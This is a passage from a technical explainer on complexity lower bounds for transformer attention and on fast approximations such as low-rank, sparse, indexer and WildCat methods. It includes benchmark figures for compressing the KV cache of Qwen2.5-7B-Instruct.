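The scores are at most B² in size, so the threshold lies where scores grow in proportion to log n. Attention can first single out a token at this same threshold. To hold half the weight against a million tokens with a score of 0, a token needs a score of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. The circle example needed far larger scores because its neighbouring keys were almost identical. If all scores grow more slowly than log n, no weight can be much larger than 1/n, and no head can pick out a passkey in a long text. Alman and Song's fast algorithm therefore covers diffuse heads but not the retrieval heads that matter most for distant links.

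Their algorithm is a low-rank method. It replaces e^x with a polynomial, and a polynomial of a dot product can be written as a dot product of feature vectors. With two components, for instance, (q·k)² = q₁²k₁² + 2q₁q₂k₁k₂ + q₂²k₂², which is the dot product of two vectors with three features each. The model can then sum over the keys once, as in linear attention. But the number of features grows rapidly with the width of the head. A polynomial of degree 4 in 128 components has about 12 million features.

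Alman and Song's lower bound starts from the approximate closest-pair problem, which asks for two vectors whose distance is within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest. Rubinstein had shown in 2018 that this problem, like the one in the example, takes about n² steps under SETH. In the example, two documents can miss being orthogonal by a single key word out of c log n, and separating such cases takes entries that grow like log n, well above the threshold. In the closest-pair problem, near and far pairs differ in a fixed share of their components, so smaller entries are enough.

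*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) gives an earlier lower bound. The bound covers exact softmax attention and approximations that get every output right to within a fixed percentage, for heads whose width grows faster than log n. The paper also proves that a sliding window of w tokens takes about nw steps in a version without softmax's division by the row total. The window saves work by leaving tokens out, and the comparisons inside it can't be done much faster.

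Alman and Song's result left a large gap, because it excluded only very precise algorithms. A fast method with an error of n⁻¹⁰⁰ would have been consistent with it, and no practitioner needs anything better. Haverbeck and colleagues closed the gap. At the same threshold, with values between 0 and 1, SETH rules out every error below ½. Since a program can reach an error of ½ by always answering ½, this means that no useful guarantee is possible. They added two results that bear directly on language models:

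- **Preparing the cache doesn't help.** A program may spend any polynomial number of steps, say n³, organizing the stored keys and values before a query arrives. It still can't guarantee a useful answer to each query in n^0.99 steps.
- **Sparsity doesn't help by itself.** Suppose one key is certain to hold at least 90% of a query's weight. No program can always return a set of keys that holds 90% in n^0.99 steps, even after preparing the cache.

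A row can therefore have an excellent sparse approximation that is slow to find.

### Tasks that no faster model can do

Replacing softmax attention with another mechanism doesn't remove the limit, as Alman and Yu (2024) showed in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*. They studied the task of finding the least similar pair among n documents, each described by the key words it contains. Under SETH, no algorithm can do this in n^1.99 steps when there are c log n possible key words, for a suitable c. The limit therefore applies to Mamba, linear attention, top-k selection and any future design. A transformer with a single attention head can decide whether a pair below a given similarity exists. Alman and Yu proved similar results for finding the most similar pair, although the proof needs many more possible key words when all the documents are in one list.

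Zaheer and colleagues' 2020 Big Bird paper gives a limit of this kind for sparse attention. In its example task, each of n tokens holds a vector of length 1 and must output the vector farthest from its own. One layer of full attention can do this, because the farthest vector has the lowest dot product, and multiplying by a large negative number makes that the highest score. For 0/1 vectors scaled to length 1, an orthogonal vector is always the farthest, so solving this task also solves the orthogonal vectors problem, which is conjectured to take close to n² time. A sparse layer with about n entries computes only about n dot products, so under that conjecture the model needs close to n layers.

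The limits on these tasks apply only once texts are long enough, and today's texts may not be. A million-token prompt could contain 10,000 paragraphs of 100 tokens. Comparing all 50 million pairs over 100 key words takes about 5 billion operations, while Kimi Linear, with 3 billion active parameters, uses roughly 6 billion operations on each token. Computation would therefore not stop a linear-time model from comparing the paragraphs. A more immediate obstacle is that the model's state has a constant size and may not have room for all 10,000. The limits are also on total computation, so a model could in principle get around them by writing a longer answer.

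### Why current methods work anyway

These results apply to input-dependent methods as much as to fixed ones. If SETH is true, premise 4 cannot hold for every input; it can hold only for the inputs that models receive in practice.

These limits affect the indexers in current models least, because the number of operations they use still grows as n². MiniMax's indexer compares every query with every earlier key but uses 1/32 as many operations as full attention. With equal constants, an algorithm that took n^1.9 steps would be faster than one that took n²/32 only beyond 10¹⁵ tokens, and at a million tokens it would be eight times slower. The LongCat index groups keys by eights, which also only divides the number of comparisons by a constant.

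In the tree version of Latent Sparse Attention, the work per query grows with log n. Under SETH, for long enough texts, there must be some inputs where its search misses the token that holds most of the weight. Its lower scores at 10 million tokens are consistent with this limit, but they may have other causes. The same limit applies to methods that do constant work per token, such as linear attention and windowed attention.

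Their success must therefore come from regularities in real data. Heads in trained models often attend to nearby tokens, to attention sinks, or to keys that cluster in a few directions, and a search can exploit these patterns. Training can also create such regularities, but this may make the model worse. In MiniMax's pilot model, scores on short texts declined when the indexer's loss also shaped the model's attention.

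### WildCat

Schröder and Mackey (2026), in *WILDCAT*, tried to get both a guarantee and practical speed by stating what the input must look like. WildCat builds a low-rank approximation for each text as follows:

1. It subtracts the average key from every key, which doesn't change the result of softmax.
2. It picks r keys one at a time, at random, and favours keys that the ones already picked reconstruct badly. An exact copy of a key it has already picked has no error left, so WildCat never picks it.
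3. It finds the weights that best rebuild every key's exponentiated scores from those of the r picked keys.
4. It uses these weights to merge all n values into r values, and to estimate each row's total.
5. Each query attends to the r picked keys and their merged values.

The computation grows with nr² + nrd, so it is nearly linear in n if r stays small. Nyströmformer applies a related formula, but to the matrix after softmax.

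The guarantee is that, if r is large enough, the expected largest error in any output entry is at most 3n⁻ᵃ times the largest value, for a chosen a of at least ½. How large r must be depends on the head width and on

γ = (length of the longest query × length of the longest key) / (√d × ln n)

If the head width stays constant and γ doesn't grow too fast, the required r eventually grows more slowly than any power of n. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, which apply only to heads that get wider as the text gets longer.

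Schröder and Mackey found that γ in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 14.95 at 4 tokens to 5.63 at 16,384, and they conclude that their condition holds for this model. It does in the limit, but with γ = 5.63, a head width of 128 and a = ½, their formula requires more than 10¹⁰⁰ keys out of 16,384. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026), in *Support Basis*, likewise found that the small entries assumed by Alman and Song's algorithm are rare in practice. WildCat's theorem therefore doesn't explain its results at ordinary lengths.

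WildCat works well on images. In BigGAN, an image generator, it ran 4.33 times as fast as exact attention using 96 of 1,024 keys and lowered one quality score by 1.2%, while Scatterbrain lowered the same score by 37%. In the image classifier T2T-ViT, WildCat made the largest attention layer 11.6 times as fast, and accuracy fell from 82.55% to 82.19%.

For language, Schröder and Mackey used it to shrink the KV cache of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 13 long-document tasks, without retraining the model. The table also gives the average for SnapKV, the strongest of the five rival methods on most averages.

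| Test | Full cache | A quarter kept | An eighth kept | A sixteenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right paragraph | 99.7 | 98.0 | 87.1 | 62.3 |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 56.4 | 43.4 | 35.3 | 29.0 |
| 2WikiMQA (multi-hop) | 43.7 | 33.4 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Average of 13 tasks | 53.0 | 47.3 | 42.1 | 36.6 |
| Average of 13 tasks, SnapKV | 53.0 | 45.4 | 39.8 | 33.4 |

WildCat beat its rivals on average at every size but was still clearly worse than full attention. Even with a quarter of the cache, its two multi-hop scores fell by almost a quarter, while its score for finding a paragraph barely fell. One likely reason is that WildCat chooses and merges keys without comparing them with any query, so it can't favour what the question will need, and a relay token has the same limit. Another is that Qwen never adapted to the compressed cache. The selection methods that stayed within a few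 points of full attention had at least their indexers trained on the model's own attention.
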